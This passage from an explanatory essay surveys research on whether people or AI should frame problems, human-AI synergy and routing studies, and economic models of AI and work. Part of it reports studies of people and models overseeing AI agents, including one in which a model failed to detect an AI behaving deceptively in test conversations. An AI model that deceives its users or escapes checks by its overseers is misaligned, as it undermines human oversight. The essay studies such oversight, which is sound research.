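Students and staff prefer evenings to Saturdays, students and parents prefer Saturdays to no extra hours, and parents and staff prefer no extra hours to evenings. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. If the board votes on two options and then puts the winner against the third, the order of the votes decides the result. Starting with evenings against Saturdays leads to no extra hours, while starting with Saturdays against no extra hours leads to evenings. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in the eighteenth century.

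A model could try to break the cycle by measuring how strongly each group feels. But it would then need a way to weigh a student's disappointment against a parent's, and choosing one is another decision about whose interests count. Preferences do not always form a cycle, and when everyone agrees, a model may be able to infer the goal easily. When preferences conflict, someone needs the authority to choose a rule for combining them, however well the model understands each group.

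So this argument would hold even if AI were better at framing problems, but it supports people's authority over the goal rather than their role in writing it down. People can also hand over that authority when little is at stake. Someone who asks an AI to plan "a nice dinner" loses nothing important by letting it decide what would be nice, as long as they can reject the menu.

### Someone to hold responsible

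People harmed by a badly framed problem, like the patients whom the hospital's cost-based algorithm passed over, cannot argue with a formula. They need someone who can explain the goal, has the power to change it, and stands to lose something if the choice was careless. A model can explain a goal, and its operator can give it the power to change one, but it cannot lose an election or a professional licence. The company that developed the model might pay damages, but the library's users would still have no one to vote out.

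So that someone is answerable for the goal, an identifiable person should adopt it, with a real opportunity to reject it, and record what they adopted and why. That person need not write the frame, just as ministers routinely adopt policies that their officials drafted and remain answerable for them. A person should still adopt the goal even if a model framed problems better than anyone, because responsibility doesn't depend on being the best at framing.

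Such a person can easily become a figurehead. In the World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026), the strategy director Alexandra Dobra-Kiel points out that someone may rigorously test three possibilities from an AI and never ask whether they were the right three. Better models could make this worse, because a reviewer who nearly always finds the model right has little reason to keep looking hard and may not recognise the exceptions. But even if the library's director frames problems less well than the model, users can reasonably demand that the director announce the goal before the new hours take effect, say who will lose by it, and listen to objections from people who were not involved in the decision.

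The argument has limits. A novelist choosing a subject affects few other people and owes them no account of the choice. If the town's residents voted to let a model set the library's goals, and could reverse that vote, they would have used their authority rather than lost it. They would still need a person who could carry out the reversal.

### Would everyone's frames become alike?

Dobra-Kiel also warns of "frame convergence", in which organisations that use the same models develop the same blind spots, even when their data differ. The article describes how this could happen but gives no data on whether it does.

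If people took their frames from the same model, they would be more likely to all make the same mistake. Suppose ten towns are rethinking their libraries, and each has a 20% chance of overlooking the visitors who come in to keep warm. On average, two of the ten will overlook them, whether or not the towns share a frame. If the towns frame the problem independently, the chance that all ten overlook these visitors is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million, so at least one town will almost certainly notice them and the others can learn from it. If all ten adopt the same frame from the same model, that chance is 20%, and when it happens no town has a better example nearby to learn from.

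The closest evidence is about generating ideas rather than framing problems. Shin and colleagues cite work by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski, who found that people who used ChatGPT came up with ideas similar to each other. They also cite a study by Koivisto and Grassini in which ChatGPT's ideas were more creative on average, but the best ones came from people. If framing works the same way, people would lose more than they gain by leaving it to AI, because one excellent frame is usually more useful than a dozen decent ones.

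People also converge without AI. When Salıkutluk asked ten people for questions related to the one about music streaming in Brazil, eight suggested asking how many people live there. Six suggested asking about Spotify and six about Apple Music, and GPT-3's output also included both. Managers who went to the same business schools and hired the same consultants may have had similar blind spots long before they shared a model. It is therefore unclear whether shared models will make frames more alike.

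An easy precaution is to have several people separately write down what they think the problem is before any of them consults a model, so that the model doesn't influence what they write. A model can then compare their versions and point out where they disagree.

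## When do people and AI together do better than either alone?

People who use AI often do better work than people who don't. That is a good reason to give them AI, but not necessarily a reason to keep them on the task, because the AI might have done better still by itself. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, therefore distinguish two measures. Let H be the average performance of people working alone, A that of the AI alone, and T that of the two together, all on the same scale. Then

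augmentation = T − H

synergy = T − max(H, A).

The two can diverge widely, as they did in one experiment they discuss. Participants picked out fake hotel reviews and classified photographs of birds, with and without an AI's predictions. The last two columns are in percentage points.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Augmentation | Synergy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 | −4 |
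| Bird photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 | +9 |

If accuracy was all that mattered, the best choice was the AI alone for the reviews and the team for the birds. Augmentation is the more useful measure when legal or safety reasons prevent leaving the decision to the AI, because the choice is then between a person with AI and a person without it.

### The most that routing can gain

When a person and an AI both answer a question, a router can pick one of the two answers. Even a perfect router, which picks a correct answer whenever there is one, fails when both are wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured how often both were wrong on 3,957 questions related to overseeing AI, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe. The human answer was the most common one among three people, and the AI answer came from Anthropic's model Sonnet.

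| | People right | People wrong |
|---|---:|---:|
| AI right | 49.8% | 15.5% |
| AI wrong | 12.7% | 22.0% |

The AI was right on 65.3% of the questions and the people on 62.5%. A perfect router would reach 65.3 + 12.7 = 78.0%, a gain of 12.7 points over the AI and 15.5 points over the people. Synergy is the gain over the better party, so a perfect router's synergy is always the smaller of these two gains. When the AI is the better party, this equals the share of cases where the AI errs and the person does not.

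Some of this gain can't be achieved in practice, because somebody who guesses on a true-or-false question is right half the time, and a router can't distinguish the lucky guesses from the unlucky ones. But the ceiling applies only to choosing between finished answers. A person and an AI that exchange ideas, or do different parts of a job, may reach a solution that neither would find alone.

People also complemented the AI better than a second AI did. A perfect router between people and either Sonnet or Google's Gemini would have scored 78% to 79% on the questions Shi and colleagues held back for testing, compared with 75% for one between the two models. The models' mistakes overlapped more with each other than with people's.

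### What happened in 106 experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues collected 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. These gave 370 effect sizes (differences in performance, in standard deviations). On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

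The average combines very different results for different tasks. When participants had to choose from a fixed set of options, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, with an effect size of −0.27. When they had to create something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better, with an effect size of 0.19. That gain is based on only 34 effect sizes and could be zero, since its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48. The experiments do establish that combinations did better on creation than on decisions, relative to the better of the two alone.

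This difference only loosely matches the one between open and closed problems. Picking out fake hotel reviews is a closed problem. A committee choosing between two job candidates also has a fixed set of options, but it may have no definite test for the right choice.

Whether people or the AI performed better alone mattered more. Combinations gained 0.46 when people outperformed the AI and lost 0.54 when the AI outperformed people. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. That person may shift only partway towards the AI's view. If the AI is better, this improves the person's performance but still leaves it below the AI's, as with the hotel reviews. If the person is better, they can keep most of their own answers and use the AI to catch some mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at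 judging when to trust the AI.

Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, but with four effect sizes the confidence interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87. The meta-analysis therefore provides hardly any evidence about whether people should frame problems and AI should solve them, though it is good evidence against having a person and an AI both work on the same decision, with the person making the final choice.

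### Did people have a chance to learn?

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* that the average loss partly reflects how researchers designed the experiments. They re-examined all 74 studies behind the meta-analysis. In a typical study, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, without practice, and never learned which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave any participants such feedback.

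Average synergy was 0.12 in conditions with feedback and −0.17 in those without, although neither figure clearly differs from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers. Synergy was then −0.31 without feedback, a clear loss, and 0.30 with it, though the second estimate rests on 24 effect sizes and could also be zero. Berger and colleagues think explanations help only when people can find out how reliable the AI is.

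None of the studies randomly gave feedback to some participants and withheld it from others, so something else about those ten studies may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues call their evidence tentative. Still, it is a reasonable objection to the most pessimistic reading of the meta-analysis, because a few dozen cases with an unfamiliar AI show little about how someone would work with it after a year.

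Feedback works best on closed problems because it requires a correct answer. A fact-checker can find out the same day whether a statement is true, but a library director who changes the opening hours will never find out how the rejected timetable would have worked.

There is also a mathematical reason why an AI's track record matters. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, consider a forecaster who can see an AI's forecast as well as their own. If the forecaster knows exactly how the AI's forecasts relate to the outcomes, any new information in them is useful. But suppose the forecaster knows only that the AI's forecasts are at least somewhat informative. In the simplest version of the model, some way of using them is then guaranteed never to do worse than ignoring them, and sometimes to do better, only if

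γ < δ × s.

Here γ is the largest covariance the forecaster thinks possible between the two parties' errors, so it measures how far they might make the same mistakes. The term δ is the smallest covariance the forecaster thinks possible between the AI's forecast and the truth, and s is the share of the variation in the forecaster's own predictions that is due to error. The condition always holds when the two parties' errors are unrelated or tend to offset each other. When the errors tend to coincide, a good forecaster, whose s is small, can rarely be sure of gaining anything.

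Byun and Wilder compared people's predictions with those of language models on forecasting and social science benchmarks and found that their errors tended to coincide. Telling a model to focus on factors that others may have missed reduced the overlap but did not consistently remove it.

### Why confidence was a poor guide

An obvious way to divide questions between people and AI is to keep the AI's answer when the AI is confident and use a person's answer otherwise. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tried several versions of this on questions about specialist knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. They recruited more than 420 people online and used GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, as the AI. On the 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and the people's majority answer 49.9%. The best version was right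 69.3% of the time. That is about four more questions than the AI alone, a difference that could easily be chance.

The AI alone answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and people were right on another 8.9% that the AI got wrong. A perfect router, which would send each question to whichever of the two would answer it correctly, would therefore have reached about 77.8%. The best router tested achieved less than a twentieth of the possible gain over the AI alone.

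The main problem was that the AI was often about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. On the questions about deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its correct answers from its mistakes. People also tended to struggle with the questions on which the AI had low confidence. On the 122 test questions chosen for the AI's low confidence, the AI was right 37.7% of the time and the human majority 35.2%, so giving all of them to people would have lowered accuracy. Always choosing the correct answer when either the AI or the human majority had it would have got 53.3% of these questions right, but the AI's confidence did not show which ones people could answer. Taking people's own confidence into account hardly helped.

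Shi and colleagues had no more success with other models and questions. They tested 260 combinations of question set, confidence measure and human-AI pairing. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

Shi and colleagues also found that showing people the AI's suggestions may make them less useful as a check on it. People without help were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong, compared with 20.6% for people who saw Sonnet's three most likely answers. Overall accuracy was almost the same, at 62.5% without the suggestions and 61.7% with them, because people who saw them did better on the questions that Sonnet got right. Shi and colleagues caution that this comparison between groups does not prove that the suggestions caused the change,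 but it is what one would expect if people were copying the AI.

In another of Xu and colleagues' methods, GPT-5-mini divided each question into subtasks and gave people the ones it was unsure about. This helped with finding facts and reading long documents, but all 17 final answers to the deception questions were wrong. When given a conversation in which an AI might have been deceptive, the model wrote subtasks about the conversation's topic, such as gardening, and none about whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. These subtasks were sensible questions but had little to do with the problem, so people's answers didn't help.

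Neither study's participants were specialists. Experts might have caught more of the AI's mistakes and known better when to trust their own judgment.

### Why do people delegate badly?

Routing by confidence can work well under better conditions. *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, by Fügener, Grahl and colleagues, describes a 2018 experiment in which people and an image-recognition system classified the same 100 photographs.

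| Arrangement | Photographs classified correctly |
|---|---:|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |
| Perfect router | 89.9% |

The AI delegated a photograph to people whenever its estimated chance of being right was below their average accuracy. This rule captured more than three-quarters of the possible gain. The AI's estimates were realistic, implying an accuracy of about 77%, which matched its actual accuracy, and people could often recognise the photographs that were difficult for it. On GPT-5-mini's questions, the estimates were much less realistic, and people were much less able to answer the questions that were difficult for the model.

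People in the successful arrangement classified all 100 photographs, and the researchers worked out afterwards which of those people's answers the AI would have used. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people would stay attentive if they received only the hard cases.

People who could delegate photographs to the AI did worse than if they had delegated all of them. They chose fairly sensibly among the easier photographs, but among those that fewer than 70% of people classified correctly, they were no more likely to delegate the harder ones. Reluctance to use AI does not explain this. In a second experiment, the researchers advised some participants to delegate any photograph they were not certain about. These participants delegated much more, but their accuracy was only 1.9 points higher than that of people who received no advice, a difference that could be due to chance. Enforcing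 the rule improved accuracy by 2.7 points.

Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lack "metaknowledge", an accurate sense of what they do and don't know. Even a good rule for delegating won't help them much if they can't tell when it applies.

A similar weakness leads people to underuse advice that they can see. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) showed 1,501 people GPT-4o's estimates of the probability that statements were true, then had them judge the statements themselves. People were right 73.5% of the time, about the same as the 73.3% they would have scored by copying GPT-4o. But they did worse than copying when GPT-4o gave a confident estimate. When it put the probability at 50%, they were right about 62% of the time, while copying would have been no better than guessing.

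People gave roughly the right weight to the AI's estimate but too much to their own information. Twenty-nine percent of the statements they called definitely false were true. They also spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI's estimate was certain than when it was completely undecided, though this did less harm than their overconfidence.

From these results, Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best policy was to accept the AI's verdict when its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and to give the remaining statements to people along with the estimate. They predicted that this policy would be 75.1% accurate, and that a policy with slightly different cut-offs, in which people did not see the estimate, would be 74.8% accurate. A second experiment confirmed that the two policies were statistically indistinguishable. Nearly all the benefit came from dividing the statements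 between people and AI rather than from having both consider the same statement.

### Consultants, product teams and radiologists

Professionals doing their own kind of work might use AI better than people recruited online to answer short questions. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* describes an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used the April 2023 version of GPT-4. About half of the consultants developed a new shoe through 18 tasks, such as proposing ideas, segmenting the market and drafting a press release. The others had to use a spreadsheet and interview notes to recommend which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth.

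The shoe tasks were mostly open-ended. Consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more of them, worked about 25% faster, and received scores roughly 30% higher from human graders. The brand question had a right answer, which 84.5% of consultants found without AI. With GPT-4, 70.6% found it, and only 60% of those who were also trained in writing prompts did.

The AI helped with the open tasks and did harm on the one with a right answer, the reverse of what a simple rule of "closed problems to AI, open problems to people" would predict. But the researchers had designed the brand question so that GPT-4 would struggle with it. Although the spreadsheet looked complete, details in the interviews changed the conclusion. A single question chosen this way cannot show that AI generally does harm on problems with right answers.

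It does show that a question can have a right answer and still not be closed for the people who have to answer it. The researchers knew the answer, but the consultants had nothing to test a recommendation against. GPT-4 also made their recommendations more coherent and persuasive, including the wrong ones, so a client would have found the mistakes harder to spot.

*The Cybernetic Teammate* describes a similar experiment on more open-ended work. In 2024, 791 employees of the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble spent a day developing ideas for their own business units. They worked alone or in pairs of one research specialist and one commercial specialist, and some individuals and pairs had GPT-4. The table shows how much better expert graders rated the proposals of the other three groups than those of individuals without AI.

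| Arrangement | Improvement in quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---:|
| Pair without AI | 0.24 |
| Individual with AI | 0.37 |
| Pair with AI | 0.39 |

An individual with AI did at least as well on average as a pair without it, and adding a colleague to someone who already had AI made almost no difference. The AI mainly improved the ideas people generated, not their ability to choose the best one. It also made the proposals more balanced. Without AI, the research specialists tended to suggest technical solutions, and the commercial specialists tended to suggest commercial ones.

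Neither of these experiments had GPT-4 do the work alone, so they measure augmentation, not synergy. GPT-4's unedited proposals might have scored as well as those of the people who used it.

A Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, with about 106,000 women, used AI software to estimate the risk of cancer from each mammogram. One radiologist then read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest risk. In the comparison group, two radiologists read the scans without AI. Gommers and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, found that screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that the radiologists'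 reading workload fell by 44%.

A woman either has cancer or doesn't, but the answer may not be known until long after the scan, so no one can simply check the AI's verdict and approve it. The Swedish system instead used the AI partly to direct radiologists' attention to where it was most likely to matter. Every group in the trial had radiologists, so the trial also doesn't show whether radiologists and AI together did better than the AI alone.

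### What stronger models change

Much of this evidence is old by the standards of AI. The meta-analysis covers studies only up to June 2023, the photograph experiment used a system from the 2010s, and the consultants and product teams used GPT-4. The two recent routing studies used newer models, but none of the studies tested the leading models of late 2026.

On closed problems, people can add less as models improve, because even a router that always chooses correctly between the person and the AI cannot raise accuracy by more than the AI's error rate. Xu and colleagues excluded one set of factual questions from their routing tests because GPT-5-mini already answered 98.3% of them correctly, which left at most 1.7 points to gain. When a reliable checker is available, as in formal mathematics, a person doesn't need to judge whether a solution passes.

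Vaccaro and colleagues point out that even when the AI is more accurate overall, a person may be worth including if they prevent rare but very serious errors. That person has to be able to recognise those errors, and seeing the AI's answer first may make this harder. Shi and colleagues suggest testing systems that ask for the person's judgement before showing the AI's, or that show the person relevant evidence without the AI's verdict.

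Experiments on open problems give good reason to think that AI helps people, but little evidence about whether people help the AI. Only about a tenth of the effect sizes in the meta-analysis came from creation tasks, and later studies, such as the one at Procter & Gamble, had no AI-only group. If the older pattern still holds, people and AI together should do best where people still outperform AI. That would include the research planning that Epoch AI's staff did better than any model. Nobody appears to have tested this with current models.

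For some open problems, even a study with an AI-only group could not measure synergy, because the person, the AI and the team must all be scored on the same measure. Graders can score shoe designs, but there is no agreed way to score the library's timetable until the director chooses between attracting visitors and saving money. The synergy formula leaves out the contribution of whoever makes that choice, since nobody can calculate H, A or T until then.

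## What should people do as solving problems gets cheaper?

When one input to production becomes cheaper, others gain or lose value. If coffee gets cheaper, people buy more milk to go with it and less tea. Economists call milk a complement to coffee and tea a substitute for it. The advice that people should frame problems while AI solves them assumes that human framing is a complement to AI problem-solving. Economic models give this some support, but each depends on an assumption about something AI cannot do, and they differ on which human contribution becomes scarce.

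### From written rules to learned patterns

In 2003, the economists David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane argued that computers replace people in routine tasks, which follow explicit rules, and complement them in non-routine ones, such as persuading a client. The spreadsheet, for example, took over the recalculation that bookkeepers used to do by hand and made accountants and analysts far more productive (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity*, 2019).

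Autor later used the name "Polanyi's paradox" for the obstacle that kept computers out of other work. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had observed that people know more than they can tell. For example, most people recognise a friend's face at once but cannot write down how they do it, so a programmer has no rules to copy. Machine learning avoids this problem because a system can find the patterns in photographs labelled with names.

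A machine no longer needs a written method to solve a problem. A large set of examples or a way to check answers may be enough. Proving the Riemann hypothesis was far from routine, but it was a closed problem, and AI did much of the work.

A worker can lose a task to AI without losing the job. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes every job as a bundle of tasks. A radiologist reads scans, but also consults with patients, manages staff and coordinates with other doctors. If AI reads the scans, the radiologist's pay depends on how the value of the other tasks changes.

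### When better predictions make judgement more valuable

Agrawal and colleagues treat AI as a technology for prediction, which includes estimating what is true now as well as what will happen. They use "judgement" narrowly, to mean working out how good or bad each action would be in each situation. For instance, when a bank's AI predicts that a card payment is probably fraudulent, someone still has to work out how bad it would be to refuse an honest customer.

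The model has a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one whose payoff depends on the situation. Suppose a town library decides each winter Friday whether to close at the usual time or stay open late. Half of the Fridays are cold and half are mild. Closing at the usual time is always worth 6. Staying open is worth either 10 or 0. On a cold night, for example, it might give people somewhere warm to sit, or it might just tie up staff. Until the director thinks it through, 10 and 0 are equally likely for cold Fridays and, independently, for mild ones. The table shows the expected value of the director's best choice if thinking takes no time or effort.

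| | Payoffs unknown | Payoffs known |
|---|---:|---:|
| No weather forecast | 6 | 7 |
| Perfect weather forecast | 6 | 8 |

A forecast alone adds nothing, because staying open is worth 5 on average in either kind of weather, less than the safe 6. Knowing the payoffs without a forecast helps only if staying open is worth 10 in both kinds of weather. The probability of that is one in four, so the expected value is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 6 = 7. With both, the director stays open whenever it is worth 10 in that night's weather, and the expected value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. The forecast therefore doubles the value of knowing the payoffs, from 1 to 2.

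Thinking also takes time. Suppose that working out the payoff for one kind of weather delays the decision enough to lose 20% of its value. Without a forecast, the director can get at most 5.4 by thinking, so it is better to take the safe 6. With a forecast, the director has to consider only the weather that is coming and gets 0.8 × 8 = 6.4, which is more than the safe 6, so the forecast makes judgement worthwhile.

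People who already judge very quickly are an exception. If the delay reduces the payoff by only 5%, a director without a forecast will think about cold Fridays and then, if staying open looks good, about mild ones too. Removing the delay entirely would add 0.54 without a forecast but only 0.40 with one, because the forecast has already made some of the thinking unnecessary.

In this model, people keep the work of judging because Agrawal and colleagues assume that only people can do it. They reasoned that no AI of the time could work out what people value, beyond rudimentary experiments in closed settings. But people can lose some of this work even if the assumption holds, because once they have judged a situation, someone can program the response, which is what self-driving cars depend on. Agrawal and colleagues speculate that machines will handle common situations this way and use a default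 in very unusual ones, where nobody knows enough to improve on it. People would judge the situations in between, which AI can recognise but which arise too rarely for anyone to have programmed a response.

If an AI could also learn what the library values, it could get the full 8 by itself. The case for having the director set the payoffs would then depend on the director's authority and responsibility.

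Judgement in this sense is also just one part of framing. The director in the example starts with two actions and two kinds of weather, but somebody first had to notice that the weather matters to the library's visitors and that staying open late was an option.

### Spotting an improvement and making use of it

*The Economics of Bicycles for the Mind* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2025) comes closer to the topic of framing by dividing human skill into three parts. Suppose a librarian improves the library's website one change at a time. Opportunity judgement is the ability to notice that something could be better, such as a confusing booking page. Implementation skill is the ability to make the change work. Payoff judgement is the ability to recognise a good result and get value from it.

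In the simplest version of the model, the work continues until the librarian fails to spot another improvement. If the chance of spotting the next one is always γ, the expected number of improvements is γ/(1 − γ). If each has a net value of M, the expected total value is

V = M × γ/(1 − γ).

A tool that raises M therefore helps people who spot the most opportunities most. Suppose AI raises M from 2 to 3. A librarian with γ = 0.5 makes one improvement on average and gains 1, one with γ = 0.8 makes four and gains 4, and one with γ = 0.9 makes nine and gains 9. Any useful tool raises M, so it makes opportunity judgement more valuable.

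Payoff judgement is different, because people put in less effort when they have a tool. Suppose careful work takes the librarian 3 units of effort and quick work takes none. The table shows made-up chances that a change succeeds.

| | Quick work | Careful work |
|---|---:|---:|
| Without AI | 20% | 80% |
| With AI | 70% | 85% |

If a successful change is worth 10, the librarian's best choice without AI is careful work, which is worth 0.8 × 10 − 3 = 5. With AI, the best choice is quick work, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7, so AI adds 2. A librarian with weaker payoff judgement, who gets only 8 on average from a successful change, goes from 3.4 without AI to 5.6 with it, so AI adds 2.2. The librarian with better payoff judgement gains less because changes succeed 70% of the time with AI instead of 80%, and that librarian loses more from each failure.

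If the tool raises the success rate despite the lower effort, as when an AI makes a doctor's diagnoses more accurate, payoff judgement (the ability to make good use of a finished result) also becomes more valuable. In the model, AI makes the ability to notice what to work on more valuable, but it can raise or lower the value of payoff judgement. The common claim that AI makes human judgement more valuable is therefore too broad.

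Even the result about opportunities assumes that the tool doesn't spot any itself. At present, AI does seem to miss a lot. On *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark in which a model has to recognise unprompted what kind of problem it faces, the best model in April 2026 failed 72% of the tasks.

If AI could spot improvements too, a person's value would depend on whether they spotted different ones. Suppose work stops for good the first time nobody spots an improvement. An AI that finds the next one 90% of the time would make nine improvements on average before stopping, and a librarian who finds it half the time would make one. If their chances are independent, at least one of them finds the next improvement 95% of the time, and the average rises to 19. The librarian then adds ten improvements to the AI's nine, but a librarian who notices only what the AI would have noticed adds none. The stopping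 rule inflates the figure of 19, because one extra idea can keep the whole process going. Still, the example suggests that people should try to notice things AI misses, which is a narrower aim than being good at framing.

Agrawal and colleagues also argue that better tools could make full automation less attractive. In their model, an automated system's judgement is fixed in advance, so it misses some opportunities that a person would notice, and these losses compound. If automation lowers γ from 0.8 to 0.72, the average number of improvements falls from 4 to about 2.6, and the system would have to earn about 56% more from each one to match the person. A better tool makes the person more productive, so the system would have to earn even more. But this comparison assumes that the person's tool improves while the automated system stays the same. AI agents can now change their plans as they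 work, and the progress that gives people better tools is likely to improve agents' judgement too.

### What if there are too few problems to solve?

*The Economics of Superabundant AI* (Garicano, 2025) considers a future with more computing power than problems ready for AI to work on. Getting a problem ready has a "packaging cost", which covers specifying the job, supplying the right data, verifying the result and making it safe to pay for. This is roughly the cost of turning an open problem into a closed one.

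Suppose a solved problem is worth £1 and an AI working alone solves 80% of the problems it attempts, so each attempt is worth 80p. If packaging a problem costs 30p, firms profit from packaging more problems and continue until computing power is scarce again. The computing power for one attempt then costs 50p. People earn wages partly because they save some of that computing power when they solve problems themselves. If packaging costs 90p, nobody packages new problems. AI takes over the existing work, spare computing power becomes worthless, people who know less than the AI lose their jobs, and the income goes to whoever owns the problems.

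Someone who frames a problem may earn much less from it than the organization that owns it. A hospital, for example, has patients, records and the legal right to provide treatment, so it could earn a lot from scarce problems. An employee who describes one of those problems clearly might earn little extra, especially if many colleagues could have done the same.

People lose their jobs in this model only if AI can work without them. If every problem still needs a person for judgement, accountability or a physical act, human time is the scarce input. All the income then goes to labour, although differences in pay shrink. Garicano says radiologists are in this position today. In 2016, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, and by 2017 AI was beating radiologists on some benchmarks. Yet Garicano reports that demand for radiologists and their wages were at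 record highs in 2025, because real cases vary and hospitals need someone who is liable.

If AI took over the packaging, people might be better off in this model. If it cut the cost from 90p to 10p, for example, firms would start packaging problems again, computing power would become scarce, and people would earn wages for solving problems instead of framing them. However, Garicano shows only that wages would stay above zero, so they could be very low. He also assumes that packaging one more problem always costs the same. Firms would probably package the easiest needs first, so the cost could rise until they stopped packaging more.

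### Who checks the solutions?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect verification, one part of the packaging cost, to become the main bottleneck. They classify tasks by whether they can be measured rather than whether they are routine. They think AI can take over any task that somebody can reduce to a metric, however much training people used to need for it. They criticise the bicycle model because AI systems that plan and learn for themselves increasingly supply the judgement that only people supply in that model.

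Suppose a person takes half an hour to check a report, so they can check 16 in an eight-hour day. If an AI agent writes 20 reports a day, four go unchecked. If the agent becomes ten times faster and writes 200, 184 go unchecked, and people still have good reason to trust only 16. Catalini and colleagues worry most about work that is cheap to automate but too expensive to check. A firm may profit from using such work unchecked while other people bear much of the risk.

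They expect firms to adopt a "sandwich", in which people set the goal, AI does the work, and people check the result and take responsibility for it. But fewer people may be able to do the checking, because junior staff build expertise through routine work that AI is taking over, and senior staff are turning their expertise into training data for the AI that replaces them.

When a reliable checker is available, as Lean was for the Riemann proof, verification is not scarce and people have to check only the specification. This favours people who can turn a vague standard into a test. That skill is less help with the library's opening hours, where no such test exists.

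In this account, people are still needed because AI cannot reliably check AI. Catalini and colleagues argue that AI systems share blind spots, so using one to verify another produces false confidence. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that two AI models' mistakes overlapped more with each other than with people's. If AI also framed the problems, the shortage of people to check its work would get worse, because they would have to check the goal as well as the solution.

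*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) argues that judgement is now abundant, because AI produces competent-looking judgement at almost no cost, and that the scarce things are verification, legitimacy and authentic provenance. The disagreement with Agrawal and colleagues is partly about words, because rival accounts of what AI does to judgement use the term in different senses, as *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026) points out. For a few pence, a model can write a persuasive opinion on whether the library should open late, but the director still has to decide whether to act on it.

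### Can different strengths keep people in the team?

People might remain useful even if AI were better than the average person at every task. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) illustrates this with an economy that includes coders, who score 9 at coding and 1 at writing, and writers, who score the reverse. A firm needs both skills, so its competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average scores in each, which is low when either skill is weak. A coder working alone has a competence of 2/(1/9 + 1/1) = 1.8, while a team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages 5 in both skills and so has a competence of 5. Such a team can outperform copies of an AI that is better than any of its members working alone. Imas and colleagues call this "mosaic intelligence".

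The coordinators score 1 at both tasks, so they would come last in any individual test. But they help people work together in larger teams, and earn 2.41 each, compared with 0.70 if they worked alone. The table shows how wages change when AI arrives, in units where running one copy of the AI costs 1.

| AI available to firms | Coders and writers | Coordinators |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 4.15 | 2.41 |
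| About as good as the average person | 2.90 | 1.30 |
| Better than everyone at both tasks, but no better at coordinating | 0.39 | 0.48 |

Having different strengths protects people's jobs better than their pay. When average-level AI arrives, everyone keeps their job, but specialists' pay falls by 30% and coordinators' by 46%. When AI surpasses everyone at both tasks, pay falls much further, and coordinators earn more than specialists because they can make AI teams more productive. If AI then becomes good enough at coordinating, coordinators lose their jobs first.

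Job losses can also be sudden. In a variant where people can earn more elsewhere, Imas and colleagues gradually improve the AI's coordination. All twelve specialists keep their jobs until AI-only firms become cheaper than human ones, and then they all lose them at once.

These examples are deliberately simple, and Imas and colleagues stress that they are not forecasts. They don't include framing problems either, but the first is easy to adapt by making its two skills framing and solving. Suppose an AI scores 9 at solving and 1 at framing, and human framers score the reverse. A team with equal numbers of each has a competence of 5, compared with 1.8 for the AI alone. As the AI's framing improves, the human framers add less. Once its framing score reaches about 5.7, adding even one human framer to a large team of AI copies lowers the average output. People are still much better at framing at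 that point, but each human framer is also a poor solver who takes up a place in the team. A firm might still hire them if they cost much less than another copy of the AI. People could lose well-paid framing work long before AI frames as well as they do.

### What do pay and hiring show so far?

The labour market has changed less than any of these models might suggest. Garicano cites payroll data showing that early-career employment is falling in the jobs most exposed to AI. But Imas notes in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that some studies find slower hiring in exposed jobs and others find no change in hours or wages. Imas and colleagues see no large effects on overall employment, but they do see leaner start-ups, flatter organisations and steady or rising demand for experienced managers who can direct complex work. They attribute the limited effects partly to poor coordination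 among AI agents, citing research in which teams of agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks.

Studies within firms more clearly support the idea that AI replaces implementation skill. Agrawal and colleagues collect evidence that AI helps newer call-centre staff and less experienced programmers most. Their model implies that these gains may narrow pay gaps at first, but that the gaps may widen again as tools improve and differences in people's ability to spot opportunities matter more.

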